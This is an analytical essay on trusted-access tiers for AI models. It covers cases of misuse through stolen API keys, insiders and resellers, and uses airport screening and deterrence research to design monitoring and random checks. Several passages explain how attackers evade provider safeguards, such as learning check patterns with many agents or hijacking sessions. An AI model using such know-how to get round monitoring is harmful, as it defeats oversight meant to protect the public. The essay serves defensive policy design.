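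Biology has the same difficulty. One researcher who used Claude to plan work on bird flu appeared to work at a credible institution, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. In two cases involving toxins and venoms, its classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research can lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes, with some data retained to identify misuse. Exempting vetted users from monitoring would go against that recommendation.

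### Stolen accounts

A customer whose account is stolen is like a traveller who unknowingly carries someone else's bomb. Most business customers reach an AI model through an API key, a long code that works like a password and that their software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the activity appears in the provider's records as the customer's.

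Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole several such keys while breaking into companies. Anthropic reports that they used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys. His traffic was mixed in with the key owners' traffic. In one break-in he took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

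Other thieves wanted better models as well as free use. A Russian-speaking group broke into a company that sells AI services and took its keys for several AI providers, then attacked about thirty more AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. Anthropic also reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. So attackers already consider membership of a trusted tier worth stealing, which is the behaviour the RAND model handles worst when membership is small.

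Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from its customers, not from its own systems. This is reassuring about Anthropic's security, but it also means that attackers can get into a trusted tier through whichever member's computers are least secure.

### Insiders and downstream customers

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited number of companies because it considered the model too dangerous for general use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a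 report of access through a supplier's systems.

This group got access to Mythos without having to pass the vetting, through someone who already had a legitimate connection to the company. The group was small and seems to have done no damage, but a foreign intelligence service could have used the same connection much more quietly. The group still had access when the story appeared, which suggests that the provider was not monitoring this route closely enough.

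An attacker can also become an insider by taking a job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes bans on accounts linked to several suspected schemes in which people used AI to get IT jobs by deception. OpenAI doesn't report that these people wanted access to their employers' AI. But someone hired under a false name at a vetted security firm would enter the trusted tier on the firm's reputation, without the provider checking them individually. Anthropic requires background checks for members of its two higher cybersecurity tiers, which address this risk if the employer does them well.

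Downstream customers, who use AI through someone else's product, are the hardest for AI providers to see. Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutes. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so the content couldn't be reviewed later. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. In another case, a single account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

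Anthropic could not have learned who these people were by vetting the partner, however thoroughly. The cybersecurity programme's limits on serving clients address this problem, but they work only if members obey them or the provider notices when they don't.

Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of all misusers have vetted accounts. Without that figure, nobody can tell how close an AI provider's trusted tier is to the break-even point.

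### Protecting the login

Providers have responded to account theft mainly by tightening security requirements for members. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members with access to its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter form of login. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. From 1 September, individuals also had to use a passkey stored on a physical device.

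A passkey replaces the password with a secret code that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the device proves to the real website that it has the code, so a fake website has nothing to collect. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the passkey, which protects the account at each later login, from the identity check at enrolment, which connects a real person to the account. Members who don't set up a passkey return to the standard level of access. This is a good way to enforce the rule, because they lose the exemption but can still use ChatGPT.

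A passkey protects only the login. The website then gives the browser a temporary session token that keeps the user logged in, and anyone who copies the token is logged in too. This happened to Claude users in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* reports that general-purpose malware on their computers had copied their session tokens, along with saved passwords and other data. Paganini (2026), in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, points out that a thief with a live session also avoids two-factor login, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. The thieves used up their victims' paid allowances, and Anthropic revoked access and refunded unauthorised charges.

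These thieves weren't looking for trusted accounts in particular, but the same malware on a security tester's laptop would collect a much more valuable session. A provider could reduce the damage by ending sessions sooner, or by asking for the physical key again whenever a member switches on the relaxed safeguards. It could also require better-protected computers. According to Anthropic, members of Red Team Access must use devices that their organisation controls, but only the most restricted tier, Specialized Access, explicitly requires managed devices with malware protection.

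### Expiring keys and seat limits

Software can use an API key with no person present to touch a physical security device, so providers limit how long keys last. Defense Access, the broadest of Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers, currently requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it won't allow long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to a system in which their software proves where it is running and receives temporary credentials.

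If keys expire after seven days, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. The key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks would have expired within a week. But an attack accelerated by AI can succeed much sooner. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, criminals used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Replacing a key also doesn't help if the thief still has access to the computer that receives the new one. One criminal operation kept collecting new sessions from infected machines after the old sessions had been reset.

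Anthropic relies on applicants' word for some of these protections and enforces others itself. On its developer platform, it keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements for keys, so a careless customer can't forget to meet them. Providers have a much harder time checking remotely that a firm does background checks or controls its laptops.

Seat limits reduce the number of accounts a thief can target. If each seat has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year is 22% for a firm with 25 seats, 53% for one with 75, and 99% for one with 500. The limits of 25 and 75 in Anthropic's higher tiers are useful, though even a firm within them can expect a theft eventually. Anthropic also counts every administrator as a seat, which discourages firms from handing out administrator accounts freely. Defense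 Access has no default seat limit, and a large company that gives it to everyone who does some security work will almost certainly have a member's account stolen at some point. Seat limits also don't restrict what a thief can do with a stolen account.

### Vetting members again

A member who was honest at enrolment may change later, and a company may lose its accreditation, dismiss its testers or get a new owner. If members were screened much more lightly, Jackson and colleagues would become concerned once an attacker had held trusted status for six months or more. They suggest one or two further background checks a year at partly random times, which could double or triple the cost per member.

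Random timing makes checks harder to plan around, but it lengthens the average wait for the next one. If the provider checks each member exactly every six months, a member who turns at an arbitrary moment waits three months on average for the next check. If it instead gives each member a one-in-six chance of being checked every month, it does the same number of checks, but the average wait is six months. A member who plans around the fixed schedule can act just after a check and have six months before the next one, while under the random schedule he has only a 33% chance of getting that long. A provider could combine the two by picking dates at random but never letting more than, say, nine months pass between checks.

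A provider can also vet members again when something looks wrong. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This focuses vetting on suspicious members, but the provider needs monitoring to identify them.

### Catching a stolen account

Even thorough, frequent vetting can't detect a stolen account, because the account's owner would still pass. Suppose 4 of the 10 vetted misusers in the running example are impostors and the other 6 are thieves using members' accounts. If the provider improved its vetting so that half as many impostors got through, 8 misusers would remain, and perfect vetting would still leave the 6 thieves.

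Monitoring can detect a stolen account because the thief has to use it. He may work at different hours, from another country or in another language, or attack companies that the owner has no contract to test. None of these signs proves theft, and a security firm's work changes with every client. But software can compare an account's activity with its past activity, which is much easier than deciding whether a stranger's request is malicious. This comparison requires stored records, so a vetted customer with zero data retention gives up much of its protection against thieves.

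The month-long campaign on stolen keys shows that such monitoring can be slow, especially when the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's. A provider can make misuse easier to spot by asking members to keep their exempted work in a separate workspace, where there is less ordinary traffic around a thief's requests. Anthropic gives this advice to customers with more than one tier.

Asking the owner's security team about unusual activity can also expose a thief, but not an impostor, who will say the work was his own and authorised.

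## Does it help to keep the rules or the timing of checks secret?

A provider can try to make its checks harder to evade by hiding the criteria for a trust tier, the check rate within the tier, or which sessions will be randomly checked. Criteria are hard to hide from people who have to meet them, and a check rate often deters more misuse if users know it. The choice of sessions is most worth hiding, because a user who can predict it can behave well in those sessions and misuse the model in the others.

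### Users can work out the criteria

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their main entry requirements, since applicants have to know what evidence to send. A provider could still keep some criteria secret, such as the signs that make it doubt an application. But users notice which requests the filter blocks, and they tell each other. Writing about airport security in 2002, Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that people repeatedly exposed to a fixed selection rule will learn which of them it selects. They concluded that such a rule protects no better than choosing passengers at random.

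Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that this depends on how many people the attackers have, whether the system rates each of them independently, and how much risk they will accept. In their model, everyone gets basic screening, and passengers rated as high-risk also get a thorough search. In one example, basic screening stops 20% of attackers, a thorough search stops 85%, and the system rates an attacker as high-risk 60% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know his rating then succeeds with probability

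0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%.

Suppose he attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he doesn't know his rating, he attacks. If he learns that it is high, his chance is only 15% and he gives up. He then attacks only in the other 40% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those, so his overall chance falls to 32%. In this example, letting the attacker learn about the system makes the airport safer.

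The result depends on how bold the attacker is. The 25% row below is Martonosi and Barnett's example, and the other rows apply their model to different attackers.

| Lowest chance of success he accepts | Succeeds without knowing his rating | Succeeds if he learns it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 25% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 0% (stays away) | 32% |
| 90% | 0% (stays away) | 0% (stays away) |

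So a secret rule helps most against fairly cautious attackers, whom uncertainty keeps away. It does nothing against reckless ones.

Attackers also gain from working in groups. If two attackers are rated independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a low rating, and a pair that knew which one did could succeed 51% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that ratings are independent, because intelligence services may recognise connections between members of a group. An attacker with thousands of false AI accounts is like a very large group, so a provider should expect him to learn any fixed rule that has visible effects. Linking his accounts and treating them alike would remove much of this advantage.

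A provider would usually gain more by improving the checks that everyone gets. In another of Martonosi and Barnett's examples, the system identifies half of all attackers, basic screening stops 20% of those who go through it, and a thorough search stops 50%. Improving both kinds of screening by five percentage points stops as many attackers as raising the share identified by about 17 points. Martonosi and Barnett admit that these figures are guesses, but the reason for the difference is general. Better identification helps only to the extent that a thorough search stops more attackers than basic screening does, while better basic screening also stops more of the attackers who have learned how to get a low rating.

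### When to announce where checks will fall

People are bad at guessing detection rates, as the experiment with Red Cross donations showed. Publishing the rate strengthens deterrence if users underestimate it, but weakens deterrence if they overestimate it. A provider that reviews 1% of accounts a month might prefer its customers to think it reviews 10%, but they would believe that only until an employee or an auditor revealed the real figure.

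A provider that can't run enough checks to deter everyone can instead concentrate them and announce where they will fall. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analysed this choice for school exams, using speeding drivers as a comparison. If learning takes pupils a lot of effort, announcing exactly what the exam will cover gives them a reason to study at least that much, whereas they might not study at all if it could cover anything. In general, predictable enforcement is better when monitoring is very expensive, and random enforcement is better otherwise.

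For a group of identical users, the arithmetic is simple. If the affordable check rate is below the rate needed for deterrence, then

largest share of users deterred = affordable rate / required rate.

In the running example, the provider can review 1% of accounts a month, but deterring an ordinary vetted firm takes a 9.5% monthly chance of review. If all 100,000 accounts belonged to such firms, spreading the checks evenly would deter nobody. The provider could deter about 10,500 of them by concentrating the checks on that group and telling those firms it was doing so. The other firms would know that nobody was checking them, but the 1% rate wasn't deterring them anyway.

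Real users differ in what they stand to gain. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, work out when it pays to divide people into groups that are no different in risk and check one group harder. A person breaks the rule if the gain exceeds pT, the chance of a check times the penalty. The share of people who break it is therefore

1 − F(pT),

where F(pT) is the share whose gain is no more than pT. If the first few checks deter the most people and later ones deter fewer, the police should check everyone equally. If a few checks achieve little and deterrence improves faster at higher rates, a crackdown works better.

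In the simplest example from Eeckhout and colleagues, there are 100 citizens and enough police to check 50. Half the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. If the police check people at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour has nothing to do with crime. If the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that two groups are enough to minimise crime. The less-checked group can still get some checks, whereas the plan Lazear studied leaves part of the material completely untested.

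Belgian police have announced crackdowns on speeding, naming a stretch of motorway and a six-hour period but not the exact place, direction or time of the radar check. On the two main motorways, an announcement raised a driver's chance of passing a radar from 1–2% to 20–24%. It reduced speeding by 5–19%, depending on the road and the estimation method. That is a modest response to such a large increase in checking, so a provider shouldn't count on users reacting as sharply as the formulas imply.

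When the police's ticket budget more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they announced about five times as many controls but kept the intensity of each roughly the same. This matches the theory's recommendation, so a provider that hired more reviewers should closely check more accounts before making each check more intense.

Eeckhout and colleagues assume that people can't easily move from the heavily checked group to the other one. Belgian drivers had little reason to switch, because the country roads were slow. On an AI service, a crackdown limited to certain dates would mostly lead patient attackers to wait. A crackdown on particular vetted organisations should work better, since a firm can't quickly acquire a new history and accreditation. But a thief can choose whose account to steal, so the provider should tell each organisation privately that it is being checked more heavily and not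 publish the list.

### The drunk-driving experiment in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan that tested what happens when people can learn where the checks are. The researchers worked with the state police on a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011, before which checks had been extremely rare. Of 223 police stations, the researchers randomly assigned 76 to run no campaign, 75 to run fixed checkpoints and 72 to run rotating ones.

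Before the assignment, police chiefs had ranked the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. Stations with fixed checkpoints were supposed to use only the best place, on the best day of the week. The other stations rotated among all three places on random days. Checks ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months.

Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and night-time deaths by 36% during the campaign and the 90 days after it, though the evidence on deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either. The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives the effects of rotating checkpoints as falls of 17% in accidents and 25% in deaths, but in the main text these are the average effects of both strategies together.

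Rotation apparently worked better because drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints and still drove drunk elsewhere. Police caught an average of 1.26 drunk drivers per night across all checkpoints. At fixed checkpoints, the number caught per night fell by about 0.1 each week, while at rotating checkpoints it hardly changed. Because the fixed checkpoints also stayed on one day of the week, the experiment can't show whether drivers learned the place or the day.

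After the campaign, the police held one more check at the second-best place in every area. In areas where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas. They caught 32% fewer even where the earlier checkpoints had all been on other roads, though this second effect faded after about 39 days. The researchers think drivers who had seen a checkpoint on one road suspected there were others. Visible checks can therefore deter people in places the police never visit, as long as people don't know which places those are.

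Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns, each with 20 checkpoints. The best plan for Rajasthan spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 60% of them away from the main road, which cut drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign raised the reduction to 72%. When the simulated drivers already knew the police's general strategy, the best unannounced campaign was short and put 90% of checkpoints on the main road. The other 10% were needed to keep drivers from switching to unchecked roads. These results come from a model, but they support telling people that checks are under way, keeping each night's location secret, and setting a minimum check rate for every tier.

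### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Even unannounced checks can be predictable. US nursing homes get no warning of inspections, but *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi) finds that the timing often follows a regular pattern. Homes put in less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and patients' survival rises and falls with that effort. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), an experiment with fish vendors in Chile, found that hiding illegal fish was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other arrangement. More checks on a predictable schedule gave the vendors more chances to learn it.

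Choosing the dates of checks at random doesn't help if the provider then publishes them. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that try to outwit their auditors. In one version, the auditor picks four of twelve periods at random and discloses them, so the company knows that the other eight are safe. In another, the company knows how the auditor chooses but not which periods were chosen, so at the start each period has a one-in-three chance of being audited. A company that could see the audits happening would still know after the fourth that the remaining periods were safe. A provider can avoid this by making a separate random draw in each period, so that users can't predict the next check from past ones.

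Staff shouldn't pick the random checks themselves. According to *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025), software should preferably decide whom to search, because guards' own choices would not be properly random. The study also found that guards are hard to schedule for random times without leaving them idle. An AI provider that keeps logs mostly avoids this problem, because its reviewers can work normal hours on sessions software picks from any time of day.

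### Random dates or regular reviews

Regular reviews have some advantages for repeated vetting of members. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm that profits from its reputation and can let its quality slip between inspections. If inspections serve mainly to motivate the firm, they should be random, with the same probability at every moment. If they serve mainly to inform the inspector, and the firm needs little motivation, they should follow a schedule, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little.

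The lowest average number of random inspections per year that keeps the firm working is

m = (r + λ)q / (1 − q), with q = k(r + λ) / λ.

Here r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is how quickly quality can change, and k is the cost of full effort relative to the income from a perfect reputation. If r is 0.1, λ is 0.9 and k is 0.45, then q is 0.5 and one random inspection a year is enough. Scheduled inspections would have to happen 1.44 times a year, or every 8.3 months. A firm that has just passed a scheduled inspection knows the next is a long way off, so the gap between inspections has to be short enough to motivate it even then.

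When both purposes matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the inspector checks some firms immediately and inspects the rest at random at the constant rate m. With the numbers above and a three-month holiday, the inspector would check 28% of firms as soon as it ended.

Scheduled inspections could suit the slow-changing parts of vetting, such as accreditation, device security and staff background checks. They are much less suited to detecting misuse, which a user can start or stop within minutes. If λ rose to 12, meaning quality could change about once a month, even scheduled inspections would have to be at most 24 days apart. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It finds that predictable inspections are best when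 the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as preventing misuse clearly does.

A provider can also run checks in response to events. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about outside reviews of AI developers, suggests combining periodic reviews with extra ones after material changes in risk. It warns that developers and reviewers may disagree about whether a change is important enough. A provider with a trust tier could avoid most such disagreements by listing the triggers in advance, such as a new owner or a lost accreditation.

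### Automated agents learn faster

The drivers in Rajasthan learned from the checkpoints they happened to meet, and the researchers found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread quickly. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, can run many sessions at once and record what happens in each. If a random 1% of sessions led to a visible response, a user would need about 300 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That would take a person two months at five sessions a day, but a group of agents could do it almost immediately. A provider therefore can't expect to keep its check rate secret if users can see the checks.

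Learning faster helps an agent little if the provider decides at random, independently for each session, whether to check it, and publishes the rate. However many sessions the agent runs, it can learn only that rate, not whether the next session will be checked. It learns even less if the provider checks by reviewing logs, because users can't see those reviews.

The provider can't hide what it does after finding misuse. If it closes an account right after a suspicious session, an attacker with many accounts can gradually learn what reviewers recognise. Closing a group of linked accounts together, some time later, would make it harder for the attacker to identify the cause. But the misuse would continue in the meantime, so waiting is reasonable for spam but much too risky for an attack on a hospital.

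Agents also affect how a provider should sample. Suppose an account has 10 harmful sessions in a month and reviewers read five of its sessions at random. If the account has 100 sessions in total, the reviewers have a 42% chance of reading at least one harmful session. If agents bring the total to 10,000, the chance falls to 0.5%. Sampling 5% of sessions would keep the chance at about 40% in both cases, but reviewers would have to read 500 sessions from the larger account. For customers that run many agents, software would probably have to read the random sample first and pass only the doubtful sessions to people.

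## What happened when airports excused vetted passengers?

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, has run two large programmes that excuse vetted people from some or all of the ordinary search. Members of PreCheck get a lighter search, while airline crew in Known Crewmember could usually skip the search. Both programmes kept some random checks. PreCheck's problems arose mainly when TSA let in passengers it hadn't vetted. In Known Crewmember, some members passed the vetting and then worked for smugglers.

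### How PreCheck works

Applicants provide identity documents, proof of citizenship or immigration status, and fingerprints. According to TSA's *Intent to Request Revision from OMB of One Current Public Collection* (2026), the agency then searches criminal, immigration, intelligence and regulatory databases, and most applicants hear back within three to five days. Membership costs about $80 and lasts up to five years. During that time, the FBI can keep comparing a member's fingerprints with new criminal records, so TSA can learn of an arrest without vetting the member again. Applicants don't need an interview, unlike those applying to the border programme Global Entry, according to TSA's *Supporting Statement A* (2026).

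TSA (2024) announced in August 2024 that PreCheck had passed 20 million active members. For the 2026 fiscal year it projected about 2.8 million new enrolments and 2.2 million renewals. Some people, including members of the armed forces, federal judges and officials with certain security clearances, get PreCheck without applying because the government has already vetted them.

PreCheck members usually keep their belts and light jackets on and leave laptops and small liquids in their bags. They also keep their shoes on, as ordinary passengers have generally been able to do since July 2025. *Aviation Security* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described a more important difference. PreCheck lanes used a metal detector where standard lanes used a body scanner, and a metal detector can't find a non-metallic explosive.

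But members' bags still go through an X-ray machine, because even a passenger who could pass any background check might unknowingly carry a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* describes a 1955 case in which a man hid a dynamite bomb in his mother's suitcase, killing all 44 people on her flight.

TSA uses two kinds of random check on PreCheck passengers. Its computer system sends some eligible passengers to the standard lane at random. At the checkpoint, the metal detector randomly selects people for a further search, and staff swab some passengers' hands for traces of explosives. TSA keeps the rates secret.

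Excluding eligible passengers from PreCheck at random has a weakness, because the airline prints the PreCheck mark on the boarding pass. An attacker who gets a pass without the mark can leave his weapon at home and book another flight. If the system excluded 20% of eligible passengers at random, he would need only 1.25 bookings on average to get a marked pass. A random search at the checkpoint is much harder to avoid, because he learns about it only after he has arrived with the weapon. An AI provider would create the same weakness if a vetted customer could see, before starting a session, whether reviewers would read it.

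### How unvetted passengers got into the lane

PreCheck began in October 2011 with frequent fliers on two airlines and members of the border programmes. By April 2014, 5.6 million people were on its lists, but only about 181,000 of them had applied to TSA. Most of the others qualified as members of a border programme (2.5 million) or the armed forces (2.2 million). A further 1.5 million frequent fliers kept their access because of their airline status in 2011. TSA trusted these frequent fliers partly because of the watchlist check that every passenger gets.

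These groups weren't large enough to fill the lanes. Opening a PreCheck lane usually meant closing a standard one, so an underused PreCheck lane made everyone else wait longer. TSA's head had also set targets of giving lighter screening to 25% of passengers by the end of 2013 and 50% a year later. The agency reached the first target largely by including people who had never applied. The number of passengers who got lighter screening rose from 2 million in September 2013 to 7.6 million in October.

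Part of this increase came from an algorithm that scored every passenger on every flight, using reservation details and other data. Passengers who scored well enough received a PreCheck boarding pass for that trip. TSA acknowledged that this carried some risk, so it excluded some passengers from PreCheck at random, with a higher chance of exclusion for those whose data suggested a higher risk. This is in principle a sensible way to set unequal check rates, but the scores were based on far less evidence than TSA had on people who applied for PreCheck.

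The other route was Managed Inclusion, which exempted randomly chosen ordinary passengers from the standard search and used some quicker checks instead. TSA introduced it in November 2012 to fill PreCheck lanes when few eligible passengers were around. An officer held a tablet computer that assigned passengers to the PreCheck lane or the standard one. Officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour watched those going through the PreCheck lane, and either a dog sniffed them for explosives or staff swabbed the hands of some of them.

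TSA had tested each of these checks separately and concluded that each was effective, but GAO found that TSA had never tested them together. TSA planned to start doing so in October 2014 and expected to take 12 to 18 months, but it couldn't show GAO a plan for how or where it would run the tests. This concerned GAO because some of TSA's earlier studies had used poor methods. In one study of behaviour detection, for example, TSA had not chosen the airports at random, so the results might not apply to other airports.

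Testing checks separately can overstate how well they work together, because they may miss the same people. Two checks that each catch 60% of attackers will together catch 84% if their failures are independent, but only 60% if they miss exactly the same attackers. In Managed Inclusion, the dogs and the swabs were both used to detect explosives, so neither would have found a ceramic knife. The behaviour officers might have noticed the passenger carrying it, but GAO had reported in 2013 that TSA hadn't shown they could reliably identify dangerous passengers.

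Staff also didn't always carry out the checks as designed. Between January and April 2014, airports sometimes failed to meet TSA's requirements for swabbing hands. An AI provider that replaces one check with several lighter ones should therefore test the combination under normal working conditions, for instance by having staff stage misuse from a vetted account.

### A notorious offender with a PreCheck boarding pass

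On 29 June 2014, a former member of a domestic terrorist group flew with a PreCheck boarding pass. The traveller had been convicted of murder and offences involving explosives, and had served years in prison. After a whistleblower reported the case, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, investigated it and published *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015).

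The traveller had never applied for PreCheck and hadn't come through Managed Inclusion. The scoring algorithm had assigned the lighter screening, even though TSA would have refused the traveller's application for PreCheck. TSA rejects anyone convicted of any of 28 listed offences.

An officer at the checkpoint recognised the traveller from news coverage and told a supervisor, who told the officer to let the traveller through. The officer didn't feel entitled to redirect someone who wasn't behaving suspiciously. TSA wrote no incident report. It also couldn't show investigators how its system had assessed the traveller, because it deletes those records within seven days of a completed trip.

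The inspector general recommended limiting PreCheck to known members of trusted groups. TSA refused, arguing that if the intelligence agencies or the police had thought the traveller was a danger to aviation, they would have put the traveller on a watchlist. The inspector general replied that not being on a watchlist doesn't make someone low-risk, and I find no good answer to that in TSA's response.

 

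An AI provider could make the same mistake by treating an account that has never been flagged as if someone had vetted it. A provider that exempts customers automatically should at least apply the rules that would disqualify an applicant, and let its reviewers suspend an exemption when they have information that the software doesn't have.

### What changed afterwards

TSA told its officers more clearly when they could raise concerns about a passenger. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), it also adjusted the algorithm, limited Managed Inclusion to airports with dog teams, and developed plans to test it. AMU Edge reports that the changes to the algorithm and to Managed Inclusion cut the number of people getting lighter screening by 20%. But the DHS Office of Inspector General complained, in testimony about a broader review of PreCheck, that TSA had rejected most of its 17 recommendations.

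TSA also used much of the effort it saved to cut costs. In its budget request for 2015, it estimated that PreCheck and related measures would save $100 million, mostly by eliminating the equivalent of 1,441 full-time jobs. But RAND's case for a trusted tier depends on using the saved effort to screen everyone else better. An airport that cuts staff instead may be right to, but it can't assume that the exemption makes flying safer.

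Withdrawing an exemption can be difficult once millions of people have paid for it. During a partial government shutdown in February 2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced it was ending PreCheck lanes so that staff could focus on the majority of travellers. TSA reversed the decision the next day (Associated Press, *TSA says PreCheck still operational after previous announcement of suspension*, 2026).

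### Airline crew who smuggled

Known Crewmember is the closest parallel to an AI tier whose members skip human review except for random checks. Crew showed a badge and identification at a separate checkpoint and usually passed with little or no search, but officers picked some at random for full screening.

On 18 March 2016, JetBlue flight attendant Marsha Reynolds came to the crew checkpoint at Los Angeles airport with about 27 kilograms of cocaine. *Flight Attendant Who Allegedly Tried to Bring nearly 70 Pounds of Cocaine*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, reports that she was randomly selected for screening. An officer took her to a second screening area, where she dropped her luggage, took off her shoes and ran down an upward-moving escalator. Police found 11 packages of cocaine in her bag. She surrendered in New York five days later.

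Her supplier, Gaston Brown, had paid her to carry drugs or cash six times since October 2015, according to *Jamaican Man Who Supplied Flight Attendant with 60 Pounds of Cocaine* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California). Brown went through airport security separately, using stolen identities, and took the suitcases back from her on the other side. The exemption therefore benefited someone who could never have passed the vetting himself. A vetted AI user can likewise pass a model's answers to someone who would fail the vetting.

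The random check found a smuggler whom nobody at the checkpoint had reason to suspect, but probably only after several successful trips. TSA doesn't publish the selection rate. If it were 5%, someone who passed through the crew lane six times would have a 26% chance of being searched at least once. The rate would have to be about 11% for that chance to reach 50%.

Other crew members kept smuggling after her arrest. ICE, the US immigration and customs enforcement agency, says one flight attendant was charged with carrying hundreds of thousands of dollars through the crew lane in 2017, in packages of $50,000 or more. The Washington Times (2024) reported that prosecutors charged four others in May 2024 with smuggling $8 million in drug money to the Dominican Republic over several years. All four pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transfer business.

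An informant, rather than random checks, exposed this group. According to *Four Flight Attendants Plead Guilty To Smuggling Drug Money* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024), a money launderer who had used the flight attendants began cooperating with investigators. He then gave the flight attendants cash from the investigators, and they carried it to the Dominican Republic. The stings also tested the crew lane, though unintentionally, and it failed to stop the money.

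The deterrence formula implies that even rare checks should have deterred the flight attendants, who earned a small percentage of what they carried. If a courier made $1,500 on a $50,000 package and stood to lose $200,000 in future earnings, a 0.8% chance of being caught would make the expected loss larger than the payment. The flight attendants may have carried the cash anyway because they thought the chance was even lower. Another possible explanation is that officers searching for weapons may not act when they find cash, which people can carry legally. KFBK (2024) quotes prosecutors as writing that crew members could take large amounts of cash past security without anyone seizing it. Checking more crew would have achieved little if officers didn't question the money they found.

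TSA has since moved crews to a successor programme, Crewmember Access Point. The smuggling cases show that criminals will recruit people who already have an exemption, which is one of the three routes into a trusted tier that RAND described. Whether most crew were honest can't be judged from these cases, because nobody knows how many smugglers the checks missed.

### Did PreCheck make flying less safe?

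Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, estimated PreCheck's effect on risk. They modelled 21 layers of aviation security against an attack on an aircraft cabin by either a lone attacker or one backed by an organisation. According to a summary by the travel news site Skift, they found that standard security reduced the risk by just over 98% and that PreCheck raised that reduction to about 99%. In the least favourable case they considered, PreCheck increased the risk by 0.1%. They also found that PreCheck saved TSA about $110 million a year.

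The improvement came from vetting applicants and from randomly excluding some passengers from the lighter lane. Managed Inclusion did not change the risk, and using it for 10% of standard passengers could save another $11 million a year.

Lighter screening has a small effect in such a model partly because the checkpoint is one layer among many. Suppose the other layers together stop 90% of attacks and the checkpoint stops 80% of the rest, for a total of 98%. If the checkpoint stopped only 70% of the rest, the total would fall to 97%. AI providers often have fewer layers. If a vetted customer has relaxed blocking and zero data retention, a weakness in the one remaining check has a much larger effect.

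The model depends on many numbers that nobody can measure well. Stewart and Mueller assume, for example, that air marshals are on 5% of flights and that one passenger in 100 million is highly likely to be a terrorist. TSA screened 708 million passengers in 2015, so that rate would mean about seven such people a year. They varied their assumptions from favourable to unfavourable, which makes the result more credible but can't correct for a danger the model leaves out.

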